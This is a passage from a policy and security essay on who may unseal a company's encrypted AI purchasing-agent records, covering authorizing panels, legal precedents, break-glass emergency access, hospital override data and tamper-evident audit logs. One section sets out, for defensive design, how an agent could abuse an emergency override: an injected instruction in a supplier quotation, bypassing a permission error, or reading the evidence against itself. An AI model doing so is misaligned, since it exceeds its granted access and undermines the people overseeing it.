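| Operator plus an independent member | Days | Depends on whether the member can overrule the operator | Good, if the member understands the technology | The operator may pay and replace the member |
| Regulator | Days to months | High, unless the regulator is also the requester | Good within its own field | Politicians and industry lobbying |
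| Court | Weeks to months, faster in urgent cases | Highest | Strong on fairness, but often needs technical experts | Low |
| Standing panel of trustees | Days | High, if several interests appoint and pay the members | The appointers can choose it | Members may want reappointment |

If the operator and an independent member must both agree to an unsealing, the member can prevent improper openings but not withholding, because the operator can still block every request. To deal with both problems, the member needs the power to order an opening alone, subject to the operator's right to appeal. The key must therefore work without the manufacturer's share.

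A court is the most trustworthy of the five but a poor choice for routine requests, because the legal costs could exceed the value of 5,000 cartons and the supplier may need the answer before deciding whether to sue. Probably no regulator is responsible for a disagreement about the number of cartons.

A standing panel is probably the best default. It could have three members, chosen by a buyers' trade association, a suppliers' trade association and an arbitration body. Each company using the panel would pay into a common fund, so no operator could punish it for an unwelcome decision by cutting its fee. Because the panel would serve many companies, its members would also see enough cases to become good at deciding them. Appeals could go to an arbitrator or a court. A manufacturer that can't find such a panel could name one independent member in its contracts with suppliers, before either side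 knows which of them an unsealing would embarrass.

### Prior review in European law

The closest legal precedent for an independent authorizer is *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Estonian court had convicted a defendant of theft and other offences, partly based on phone records that a prosecutor had allowed the police to obtain. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow a public prosecutor to authorize such access when the prosecutor's office also directs the investigation and may bring the charges.

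The Court of Justice of the European Union allows access to traffic and location data that could reveal a person's private life only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. Investigators must give reasons for their request, and a court or an independent administrative body must review it beforehand. The Court requires the reviewer to be a third party in relation to whoever wants access, able to act objectively and free from external influence. In a criminal case, the reviewer must also be neutral and have no role in the investigation. *Case Prokuratuur*, a legal commentary, adds that access is a serious interference however short the period and however little data the authorities request.

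A year later, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) dealt with an Irish system in which a police officer decided on requests, assisted by a special unit with some autonomy. Courts could review the decisions later. The judges held that these safeguards were not enough, because later review cannot prevent an unlawful opening.

These rulings limit what states may do with phone data and don't bind a manufacturer that opens its own records. If the manufacturer adopted their standard voluntarily, its compliance department would fail to meet it for much the same reason as the Irish police unit. A regulator would also fail to meet it whenever the regulator itself requested access. That is a good argument for separating the requester from the authorizer even when the requester is a public body.

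### Britain's double lock

British law requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance. Under this "double lock", a Secretary of State first approves the warrant, and then a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it too (government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). Section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to review the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court would apply in judicial review. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to decide.

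Copying the double lock would protect people in the agent record from excessive access, but it would not stop an operator from hiding its mistakes. The commissioner sees only the warrants that a minister wants. If the manufacturer's head of purchasing held the first lock and an outsider held the second, the head of purchasing could end a request by refusing it, and the outsider might never hear of it. An operator that copies the double lock therefore has to send refused requests to the outsider too.

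An outsider also needs the power to see the relevant material. In November 2023, IPCO inspectors found that the Foreign Office had relied on documents they had not seen when applying for authorizations for overseas intelligence work, and asked to see them. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024 and offered summaries instead. IPCO obtained the documents that September, after a change of government and a formal request under its power to compel disclosure. The manufacturer's authorizer is unlikely to have a statutory power like this, so the contract should give it the right to read event records and, if necessary, a disputed payload.

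### Brokers, cockpits and high-risk AI

US financial regulation settles in advance who will produce records, which avoids a dispute over each request. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a stockbroker that uses an electronic recordkeeping system must file a signed undertaking with the body that examines it. The signer, either an unaffiliated third party or a named senior executive, must have access to the records and be able to provide them. The signer promises that, on reasonable request, they will promptly supply whatever information the staff of the SEC and certain other regulators consider necessary. They also promise to help regulators obtain a record if the broker fails to download it.

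For many years, only a third party could sign the promise. Brokers complained that giving an outsider access was costly and created a security risk, and in 2022 the SEC began allowing an executive to sign instead. An executive would personally lose something by breaking the promise but still depends on the company for a salary. For agent records, the original third-party requirement is stronger, because an outsider can produce event 418 even if all of management wants it kept sealed. Threshold decryption could let the outsider do this without being able to read the records alone, which would answer part of the brokers' complaint.

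The rules for cockpit voice recordings are more useful as a guide to what happens after a record is unsealed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, listens to the recording when it investigates an accident. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114(c), it generally may not publish the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It does so at a public hearing or, if there is none, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

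Another law, 49 U.S.C. 1154, limits what a litigant can obtain. A court may order the release of unpublished parts of the transcript only after a judge has read it in private and decided that the published parts don't give the litigant enough information for a fair trial, and that the additional parts are necessary. Before releasing the recording itself, the judge must also find that the transcripts are not enough. The court must then restrict the material to that case and to people who need it there, and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence.

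The pilots lose some privacy, but at first only to investigators, and anyone else has to show why a less revealing version won't do. The carton request follows the same order, with the quantities as the transcript and the agent's reasoning text as the recording. The comparison is imperfect because a cockpit recording is mainly about the people flying the plane, while an agent's payloads may be full of strangers' data. An authorizer should therefore be at least as careful with the payloads.

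Article 21 of the EU AI Act is the provision that applies most directly to AI logs. If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider of a high-risk system must give it access to whatever automatically generated logs the provider controls. The authority must then follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Like the duties to keep logs, the duty to give access won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

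Article 21 would not help with the cartons, because the purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system and the supplier is not an authority. The article covers the logs that Article 12 requires, and an operator could perhaps meet that requirement with event records without quantities. It also doesn't require an independent party to authorize the request. The authority gives its reasons to the provider, whose main options are to comply or to challenge the request under national law.

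### Outside auditors and bills in the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an outside auditor and an internal team each assess whether a company's controls on its frontier models work, and that an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. It mentions no right for the auditor, or anyone else, to open agent records.

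The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Their commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor may well need to read some agent records to judge whether a control works, but would have to negotiate access with the company that hired it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

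The main proposals in Congress would go further without clearly filling this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see agent records while working. The article mentions no explicit right to open those records. None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft.

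The accord and the bills concern companies that develop frontier models. The manufacturer only uses such a model, so even a strong right to audit the developer might not cover the payloads in the manufacturer's store. For now, the supplier's access depends mainly on its contract and, failing that, on a court.

### Whether independent approval is slow or a rubber stamp

An operator might object that an outside authorizer will either take too long or approve everything, making the delay pointless. British figures give some support to the second complaint. In 2024, Judicial Commissioners considered 3,059 warrants for targeted interception and refused one. They refused 8 of 3,036 warrants to hack devices. Across all their powers, they refused 13 applications. In Canada, the intelligence commissioner reviewed 14 ministerial authorizations in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part (The Canadian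 Press, 2026).

Refusals, however, show only a small part of reviewers' influence. The British commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, and approved most of those applications after the applicant supplied it or revised the application. For communications data, IPCO made 320,539 decisions in 2024, rejecting 65 requests and returning 29,129, or about 9%, for more work. Applicants who expect a careful review may also drop weak requests before sending them, and no statistic captures these.

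A low refusal rate is poor evidence of how well a panel screens requests. Two panels could each receive 1,000 requests and refuse one improper request, a refusal rate of 0.1%. The first panel may have received no other improper requests because its requesters are careful, while the second may have received 99 others and approved them all.

Test requests like those in the key holders' drills can distinguish these panels. Each would contain a deliberate fault, such as a period that is too long or a trigger that never occurred. If a panel catches 29 such faults in a row, its operators can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 10% of them, because a panel that missed 10% would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). A single manufacturer might have only ten real requests a year and could hardly send 29 test requests, which is another reason for many companies to share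 a panel.

The panel would also have an advantage over the commissioners, who usually hear only from the agency that wants the warrant because the target can't be warned. In the carton dispute, the manufacturer and the supplier both know about the request, and the manager can also object. If the request is too broad, someone with a reason to say so probably will. The panel should publish its reasons, without confidential details, so that both sides can see whether it took their arguments seriously.

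IPCO's targets for communications data requests are six working hours for the most urgent ones its staff handle, the end of the next working day for the middle category and the end of the sixth working day for the rest. A supplier that has waited seven weeks can wait another seven working days, but the manufacturer should still set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if the panel misses it. Microsoft's Lockbox treats an unanswered request as refused, which is sensible when an engineer wants to see a customer's data. In a dispute, that rule would favour whichever side benefits from delay, so an unanswered request should go straight to the appeal body.

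Fast approval works only if people don't overuse it. The share of British requests in the six-hour category more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%. Inspectors found some public authorities misusing the category, and the extra urgent work delayed other requests. IPCO took this up with the authorities, and by November the share had fallen to 18%. The manufacturer's panel could reserve fast approval for cases where waiting would cause further harm, and publish how often each company uses it. But if the agent is still sending out wrong orders, even six hours may be too long.

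## Emergency access without prior approval

At 3 a.m. the manufacturer's bank warns the on-call engineer that the purchasing agent has sent 40 payments since midnight, totaling €80,000. The engineer should first suspend the agent's access to the payment tool. This stops further losses and doesn't require reading any payloads, but the bank can recall the earlier payments only until 5 a.m. Some of those payments are genuine, and although the bank can list the payees and amounts, only the payloads show which invoices the agent had read and whether anyone approved them. The authorizing panel doesn't start work until 9 a.m., four hours after the recall deadline.

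Suppose the engineer guesses that a quarter of the money went out wrongly, and that the payloads have an 80% chance of showing which payments to recall in time. Opening them now saves an expected 0.8 × €20,000 = €16,000, while waiting saves nothing. The cost is that one engineer sees the invoices and bank details of up to 40 payees. Even if the manufacturer values each exposure at €100, this comes to only €4,000. In general, break-glass access makes sense when:

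chance that reading helps × loss it would prevent before an authorizer could act > cost of the exposure

In the carton dispute, the loss from waiting for approval is close to zero because the records are safe, so break-glass access would be wrong however much money was at stake. The manufacturer should list the qualifying emergencies in advance so that nobody has to estimate these numbers during one. The list might include money leaving the company, danger to people and a suspected break-in.

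### From alarm to review

The engineer then follows a fixed procedure:

1. The engineer chooses an emergency from the list and writes a sentence about what they need to find out.
2. They confirm their identity again with a hardware security key, in case someone else is using a laptop that they left logged in.
3. The system alerts the security analyst on duty, the privacy officer and a member of the panel. It does this before releasing any content, so the engineer can't read first and block the alert afterwards.
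4. The engineer opens the smallest part likely to help, in this case the invoices and approvals for the 40 payments. Opening the agent's reasoning text takes a second declaration.
5. Access ends automatically after two hours, and the engineer has to give a new reason to extend it.
6. Someone outside the engineer's team reviews the opening within three working days.

The reviewer can use the event records to check that the agent was making payments at the time. They also check whether the engineer opened anything unrelated or kept copies, and make sure the people affected receive notice. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case should go to the panel. Suspending the engineer's emergency rights until the review is finished would be simpler, but might leave nobody able to respond the next night.

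The engineer also needs a key, and can't count on two of the three key holders answering at 3 a.m. The recorder could wrap each payload's key twice, once under the key holders' public key and once under an emergency public key that changes every day. A tamper-resistant device would hold the emergency private keys and destroy each one after two days. At 1,000 events a day, someone who took over the device could open about 2,000 past payloads, compared with 35,000 from the seven weeks before the carton dispute. The device would have destroyed the emergency key for event 412 within two days of the order, so old backups wouldn't help them either.

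### Optimistic access control

Designers of security systems usually consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of denying it. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of an employee who arrives early with an urgent proposal to send out and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The employee normally shouldn't be able to edit them, but the administrator isn't there to do it.

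Povey sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow, dangerous ones, which they forbid, and questionable ones in between, such as fixing the printer. Under "optimistic" access control, the system permits and records questionable actions, and an administrator later reverses any that were improper. This assumes that users are mostly trustworthy, that they seldom need the exception and that the administrator can undo the damage. Povey therefore requires every questionable action to have a matching action that restores the data. Povey also built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that could roll back file changes.

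Nobody can undo the reading of a payload, so it is more important to limit in advance what an emergency opens. Povey thought that optimistic access suited health care, where staff work together under time pressure, better than accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefits. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's emergency route should let the engineer read payloads and suspend the agent, but not make payments. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes a later version of optimistic access in which certain core prohibitions always apply. For agent records, these should include a ban on deletion and editing.

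Under US health-privacy law (45 CFR 164.312), hospitals and others that hold electronic health information must have a procedure for obtaining the information they need during an emergency. They must also record and examine activity in their systems. The regulation doesn't prescribe break-glass access, but many record systems offer it. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 design for a health card, describes it as a well-established practice.

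### How often hospital staff override the rules

Hospitals provide the best evidence of what happens when staff can override access rules. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed the access logs of a hospital record system in which staff could open records that their roles didn't cover. They found that staff did this too often and too widely for it to count as an exception, and that the logs were too large to audit.

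*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports figures from Røstad's doctoral thesis. They cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff had two kinds of override. The general exception, for legitimate work that the rules had failed to anticipate, accounted for 17% of all record openings. Staff used emergency access, which was for urgent cases, only 67 times.

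Hystad also says that staff used the general exception 54,096 times, but this is probably the number of patients whose records they opened. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review that describes the Norwegian research secondhand, staff used the exception to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

The main cause seems to have been that the rules didn't fit the work. Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to capture in strict rules. At Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, exceptions accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the heaviest users didn't choose their stated reason deliberately, and a reviewer can learn little from reasons chosen out of habit. Researchers interviewed 17 heavy users and found that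 about half were irritated by the procedure and the rest had grown used to it.

The volume also makes review impractical. In October 2010, Rikshospitalet's staff opened records more than a million times. If 15% of these openings were exceptions and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the review would take 2,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 16 people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated two scenarios, concluded that a full audit was not feasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Reviewing the 67 emergency openings, about two a day across eight hospitals, would be manageable. Norwegian guidance requires hospitals to follow up each one as a deviation.

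Much less is known about how many overrides were justified. In surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. But when a hospital in Oslo used software to analyze 7.3 million record openings of all kinds, it referred only 29 to managers as possible snooping. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys counted people and the software counted openings, but the software probably missed many cases.

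Fear of review can also keep people from opening records they need. In one of the surveys, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of logging had stopped them from reading something they should have read. An engineer who expects blame might leave the payloads closed until the bank's deadline passes. The reviewer should therefore treat an honest misjudgment as a reason to improve the alarms or the training, and reserve punishment for snooping.

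### Moving routine needs into an ordinary tier

When staff override the rules every day, it is usually better to change the rules. Røstad recommended adding six standard reasons for access, including referrals and requests from patients. By the time of Hystad's study, the record system DIPS had equivalents of four of them, though users still wanted more. DIPS also gave staff access automatically when a recorded decision, such as a planned appointment, meant they needed it. Oslo University Hospital decided to adopt DIPS without its emergency feature.

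The manufacturer can look for routine needs by sorting its break-glass openings by stated reason. In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, Alassia, Benítez and colleagues similarly classified log entries from users who fell outside a Buenos Aires hospital's access rules. The table shows invented figures for one quarter at the manufacturer.

| Stated reason | Openings | Usual time | Response |
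|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier asks which delivery address the agent used | 45 | Office hours | Let support staff read that field for the supplier they are helping |
| The ordering tool has failed | 9 | Any time | Correct the engineer's ordinary access, which should already cover this |
| The agent is sending wrong orders or payments | 6 | Nights and weekends | Keep break-glass access |

Only six of the 60 openings were emergencies. At half an hour per review, moving the other 54 into ordinary tiers would cut the reviewers' work from 30 hours to three, leaving them more time for each emergency. The change would also make unusual use easier to notice. If emergencies occur independently at an average of two a month, seven or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of months. After such a month, the manufacturer should check whether the agent has become less reliable or people have found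 a new routine use for the emergency route.

A low count of emergency openings can also mislead. The 67 in Norway suggest restraint only if the general exceptions are left out. If the manufacturer's engineers never use break-glass access, they may have had no emergencies, or they may be sharing an administrator's password.

The new ordinary access should be narrow. Some Norwegian institutions argued for broad access because working out what each employee needed would take too much effort, and they considered logging enough to protect privacy. If the manufacturer responded to the 45 address queries by opening all tool arguments to support staff, it would remove most of the tiers' protection.

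### Limiting an override to relevant records

The engineer in the 3 a.m. case chose which payloads to open, but software can make this choice instead. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a design for health records in which the choice depends on the patient's condition. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen, which the software matches to one or more emergencies. A fixed table lists the categories of past treatment that matter in each emergency. A separate authority then signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time. The database returns only records in those categories, so a doctor can't use a patient's stroke as a pretext to browse unrelated records.

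Muslim and Grégoire simulated six emergencies with artificial records. The system withheld between 78% (trauma) and 93% (low blood sugar) of a 500-item record, and between 85.4% and 95.5% of a 1,000-item record. The simulation used the system's own labels to decide what was relevant, so it can't show whether a doctor would have missed something important. The design relies on trusted software rather than encryption to enforce the limits.

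For the manufacturer, an alarm about payments could give the engineer access to invoices, approvals and payment arguments from the past 24 hours, while an alarm about outgoing email would give access to messages and recipients. Agents fail in ways nobody has listed, so the engineer also needs a way to open records outside these categories. Doing so should require a new reason and send a more urgent alert.

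### Break-glass encryption

Access rules and alerts depend on software that an insider might disable. *Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) describes a scheme that uses encryption itself to make emergency access detectable. A user stores encrypted files with a cloud company and might lose the key. The company can open each file once without the user's secrets, but if it does so without permission, the user can detect and prove it.

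Simpler arrangements fail this test. If the user gives the key to a group of friends, the friends can collude with the company and leave no trace, just as a quorum of the manufacturer's key holders could. If the user puts the key in a device that reveals it once, the user can detect the opening, but the company can then read every file. In Scafuro's scheme, the device keeps the key inside and decrypts one file at a time:

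1. Someone claims to be the user and asks the company to open a file. The company sends an alert to an address that the user registered earlier, and waits for a set period.
2. If the user still has the secret for that address, they can refuse. If nobody answers, the silence counts as permission. Both sides can prove afterwards whether there was an answer.
3. The company signs the request and enters it into the device with the encrypted file and a new public key from the requester.
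4. The device decrypts the file and encrypts it again with the requester's key, so the company never sees the content.
5. The device also produces a replacement copy for storage, marked as opened.

The device doesn't check that the permission is genuine, so a dishonest company can still open a file, but the mark will reveal that it did. The company might try to hide this by still supplying the old, unmarked copy. To prevent this, the device re-encrypts every file at regular intervals, adding the current time and, for any file that has been opened, the time it was first opened. A copy with an old timestamp is evidence of cheating. The device also keeps a record of which files it has opened during the current interval, because otherwise the company could have it refresh a copy made just before the opening.

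Scafuro calls the construction "admittedly impractical". After 250 working days, the manufacturer would have 250,000 payloads, and refreshing them hourly would take about 69 re-encryptions a second. The waiting period is also useless at 3 a.m., because an authorizer could respond in the same time. But the manufacturer could borrow the construction's idea of marking what someone has opened. If the emergency device kept its own signed list of opened events, an auditor could discover that someone had opened an event even after an insider had erased the entry from the access log.

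In *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues propose a related system in which encrypted data can be opened only under predefined conditions, and opening it leaves a public trace. The conditions must be ones a computer can check, such as "forty payments in three hours" rather than "the agent is doing something strange".

### The dispute over standing emergency accounts

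A standing emergency account is a permanent account with broad rights that staff use only in a crisis. Companies keep such accounts because the software that grants temporary access can fail in the same outage as other systems. If the manufacturer's login service is down, an engineer who has to log in before requesting access can't request it.

The same broad rights attract attackers, who may go unnoticed for some time in an account that nobody normally uses. Bistolfi and colleagues argue that standing accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve. They would let emergency accounts do nothing except request temporary access, which several people would have to approve. Software would withdraw the access after a short period, and each activation would alert the security team. They cite the Microsoft breach that began with an old test account as support. The breach is good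 evidence against forgotten, powerful accounts, but weaker evidence against an emergency account that someone watches closely.

Their proposal also brings back prior approval. Suppose that two of four managers must approve a request within 15 minutes, and that each has a 60% chance of answering at night. The chance that at least two answer is:

1 − 0.4^4 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4^3 = 0.82

If the access software works in 95% of emergencies, the engineer gets in 78% of the time. A cyberattack or power cut could lower that figure by disabling the software and the managers' phones at the same time.

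The manufacturer should probably use temporary access without prior approval as its normal emergency route, and keep one standing account for when that route fails. This account must work without the ordinary login service. It should require a hardware key kept in a sealed envelope in a safe, which would make the account hard for a remote attacker to use, but not for an employee with access to the safe. Any login should set off an alarm at an outside security company. The account should be able to suspend agents and open recent payloads, but not assign roles or delete logs. The manufacturer should test it twice a year and replace the key after each use.

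### Keeping emergency credentials away from the agent

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which agents have no permanent credentials for changing live systems. An agent proposes a change, and a separate program called a broker checks for a signed certificate covering exactly that change. If it finds one, the broker creates a short-lived credential and makes the change itself. If it can't determine whether the certificate is still valid, it blocks the change. People may need to act in such a case, so the system allows for emergency identities, but keeps them outside the agent's path, with separate authentication, authorization and auditing. An agent that obtained one could bypass the broker.

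Break-glass access to records works largely because people fear the consequences of misuse, and alerts and reviews can't be relied on to deter an agent in the same way. An agent can also write a plausible reason for any request within seconds. An attacker might hide instructions in a supplier's quotation for the agent to declare an emergency and open rivals' quotations. Even without an attacker, an agent that runs into a permission error might treat the override as another way to finish its task. If the agent itself had caused the incident, it could use the override to learn what evidence investigators had against it.

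Removing the override from the agent's list of tools is not enough, because the agent might find an emergency password in a manual or mailbox it can search, or be running on the engineer's laptop while an emergency session is open. A hardware key that someone has to touch helps protect against a found password. To keep agents away from an open session, the engineer should open payloads on a separate computer with no agents installed. An engineer with 40 invoices to check before 5 a.m. may still want help from a model. This should be a separate AI reader that has no email, web or payment tools and receives only payloads the engineer has already opened.

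## Recording and reviewing every access

After a break-glass opening, the reviewer has to find out what the engineer read without relying on the engineer's own account. The reviewer should be able to find this in the access log, which records who opened, searched or tried to open agent records. The log has to cover ordinary access and approved unsealings as well as emergencies, because a curious employee can more easily misuse permissions they already have than invent an emergency.

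### What an entry contains

Many access logs record too little for this. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system logged the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action each time someone opened a medical record. A reviewer could see who had looked but not why. The table shows a fuller entry for the outside auditor who read the carton payloads under request No. 7.

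| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | The auditor's name, confirmed with a hardware key |
| Role | Outside auditor |
| Purpose | To establish how many cartons the supplier quoted for, the manager approved and the agent ordered |
| Authorization number | Request No. 7, approved 27 October 2026 |
| Events opened | 412, 415 and 418 on 29 October, with the tiers read and the start and end times |
| Searches run | One, for the order number, with three matches |
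| Exports | None |
| Refused attempts | Event 419, once, outside the authorization |

The authorization number lets software compare the events opened with the events the panel approved and flag any difference. The purpose is harder to check, but a reviewer can ask whether the events fit it. One refused attempt is probably a slip, but 40 in an hour would suggest that the user is testing the limits of their access or that someone else is using their account. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* includes failed logins in what a health audit trail should show, for the same reason.

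The log should also include searches that find nothing. If an analyst searches the manager's messages for "kickback" and gets no matches, the analyst has still learned something about the manager. The AI reader's accesses should be logged too, but at 1,000 payloads a day they would make everyone else's hard to find. The manufacturer could record them in a separate file, with one entry per run listing the events the AI reader read and the alerts it raised.

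### Who controls the log

An administrator who can open payloads and edit the access log can read a rival supplier's prices and delete the evidence. Before showing any content, the software that releases payloads should therefore send a log entry to a store that the manufacturer's administrators and analysts can't change. If the store doesn't confirm receipt, ordinary access should stop. Emergency access should continue, and the emergency device should record each access in its own list until the connection returns.

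The log is itself sensitive. If it shows that someone opened one manager's approvals three times in a week, that suggests the manager is under suspicion, and a search term can reveal exactly what for. A guilty employee who could read the log would be warned in time to delete emails. The manufacturer should treat entries about open cases as payloads and let only the assigned reviewer read them. The head of purchasing shouldn't be able to see them, even to check on their own staff.

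### Who watches the access log

When the privacy officer reviews the access log, that review is also an access and should be recorded in a second log. The second log needs a reviewer too, whose visits belong in a third. Each log is much shorter than the one before. A thousand openings of payloads might lead to 50 openings of the access log, and checking those 50 might take two or three visits to the second log. But whoever controls the last log can still alter it.

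In practice, the manufacturer can stop after the first log if other organizations hold evidence that must match it. The manufacturer can chain the log entries as it does the event records, mix in a secret random number and publish one hash a day. It should publish a hash even on days when nobody opened anything, because otherwise the timing of the hashes would reveal when an investigation began.

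A hash can show that somebody changed an entry but can't restore the original, so an outside company should also receive an encrypted copy of each entry within seconds. The panel can hold the key to these copies, which keeps the company from learning who is under investigation.

The key holders' devices provide further evidence. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, every approved unsealing should appear on two of their signed lists. An outside auditor can compare these lists with the panel's approvals and the access log every quarter:

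| Panel approved it | On key holders' lists | In access log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary unsealing |
| Yes | No | No | Nobody has used the approval yet |
| Yes | Yes | No | The log failed, or someone deleted the entry |
| No | Yes | Yes | The holders released a key without approval |
| No | Yes | No | Someone hid an unapproved unsealing |
| No | No | Yes | Break-glass access, which the emergency device's list should confirm |

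If the access log has 37 unsealings and the holders' lists have 40, three are missing from the log. To hide them, an insider would have to change the log before the day's hash was published, change the outside copy, and persuade two holders to alter their lists. The auditor could also be corrupt, but the supplier's trade association could appoint a different auditor the next year to repeat the comparison. The comparison still can't detect unsealings by a colluding quorum of holders, because they leave no entries to compare.

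### Proving that secret orders followed the rules

Published hashes show outsiders that a log exists and hasn't changed, but not that the accesses it records were proper. American courts have a similar problem with orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the user. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) draws on criticisms by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, who observed that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. People who don't know about an order can't appeal it, and nobody can tell how much surveillance takes place.

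Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each order, giving such details as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues designed a system that can reveal less while proving more. It uses commitments, which are hashes of a document and a secret random string, like those in the event records. The court can later open a commitment by publishing both, so that anyone can check them against it. The parties post their commitments to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

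1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that, for example, the email address in it is the one in the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the first commitment.

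The proofs are zero-knowledge arguments, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The key holders' proofs of correct decryption are a simpler example. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, the prosecutor could not have posted a valid proof, because no judge's commitment would have matched the forged orders.

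Naming the matching order could reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without saying which one. In tests, each proof was 287 bytes, not counting the commitments it referred to. Creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one against 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

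The system can also produce totals that no single court has to reveal its part of. The same method would suit the companies that share the manufacturer's panel, which might want to publish their total number of break-glass openings without admitting how often each one's agents go wrong. Each company splits its number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers. In this example the numbers wrap round at 17:

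| | Openings | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Company B | 0 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Company C | 5 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 9 | 4 | 12 |

The servers publish only their sums, 9, 4 and 12, which add up to 25 and wrap round to 8. No server can work out any company's number unless all three collude. In Frankle and colleagues' version, the servers belong to the 12 federal circuit courts. Adding up figures from 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded a limit, such as ten orders against Google, took much longer.

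If the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing, or post false commitments that agree with each other. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to catch this by asking for the ledger entries when the data is used as evidence. Even a bare commitment can reveal too much, since a gang in a quiet district might change its behavior if it learned that the local judge had approved some surveillance. To reduce this risk, judges could sign as "some court in this circuit". In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News.

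For a single manufacturer, the zero-knowledge proofs are probably not worth the effort, because both sides of a dispute can see the panel's decision. The commitments and expiry dates take little work, and if the panel posts them for every decision, anyone can count its decisions and notice when a seal is overdue for opening.

### Random samples and automatic explanations

Somebody still has to judge whether each access was justified. If the manufacturer's staff open payloads 10,000 times a year, reading every entry would take weeks, so a reviewer might check a random sample. If a proportion p of accesses is improper, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is:

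1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 150, the chance of seeing at least one improper access is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The sample is therefore a good test of whether the manufacturer has a widespread problem, but a poor way to catch individuals, because the reviewer would see on average only three of that year's 200 improper accesses. If 0.1% of accesses were improper, the chance of seeing any would fall to 14%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000. The reviewer also has to recognize improper accesses, and one who misses half of them would have only a 78% chance of finding any at the original 2% rate and sample size of 150.

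Fabbri and LeFevre tried to explain accesses automatically, so that people need to review only the unexplained ones. Their software searches the hospital's database for a path from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record. At the manufacturer, a path could run from event 412 to the carton case, then to the analyst assigned to that case.

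They tested this on one week of the Michigan log, which contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. A few simple rules based on appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of them. But most of the accesses were repeats, by employees who had opened the same record before. When an employee opened a record for the first time, the rules for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of cases, largely because the database linked patients to doctors but not to the nurses working with them. The researchers then grouped employees who often opened the same records, and counted a patient's appointment with one member of a group as a reason for another member to open that patient's record. This raised the share of all accesses explained to over 94%.

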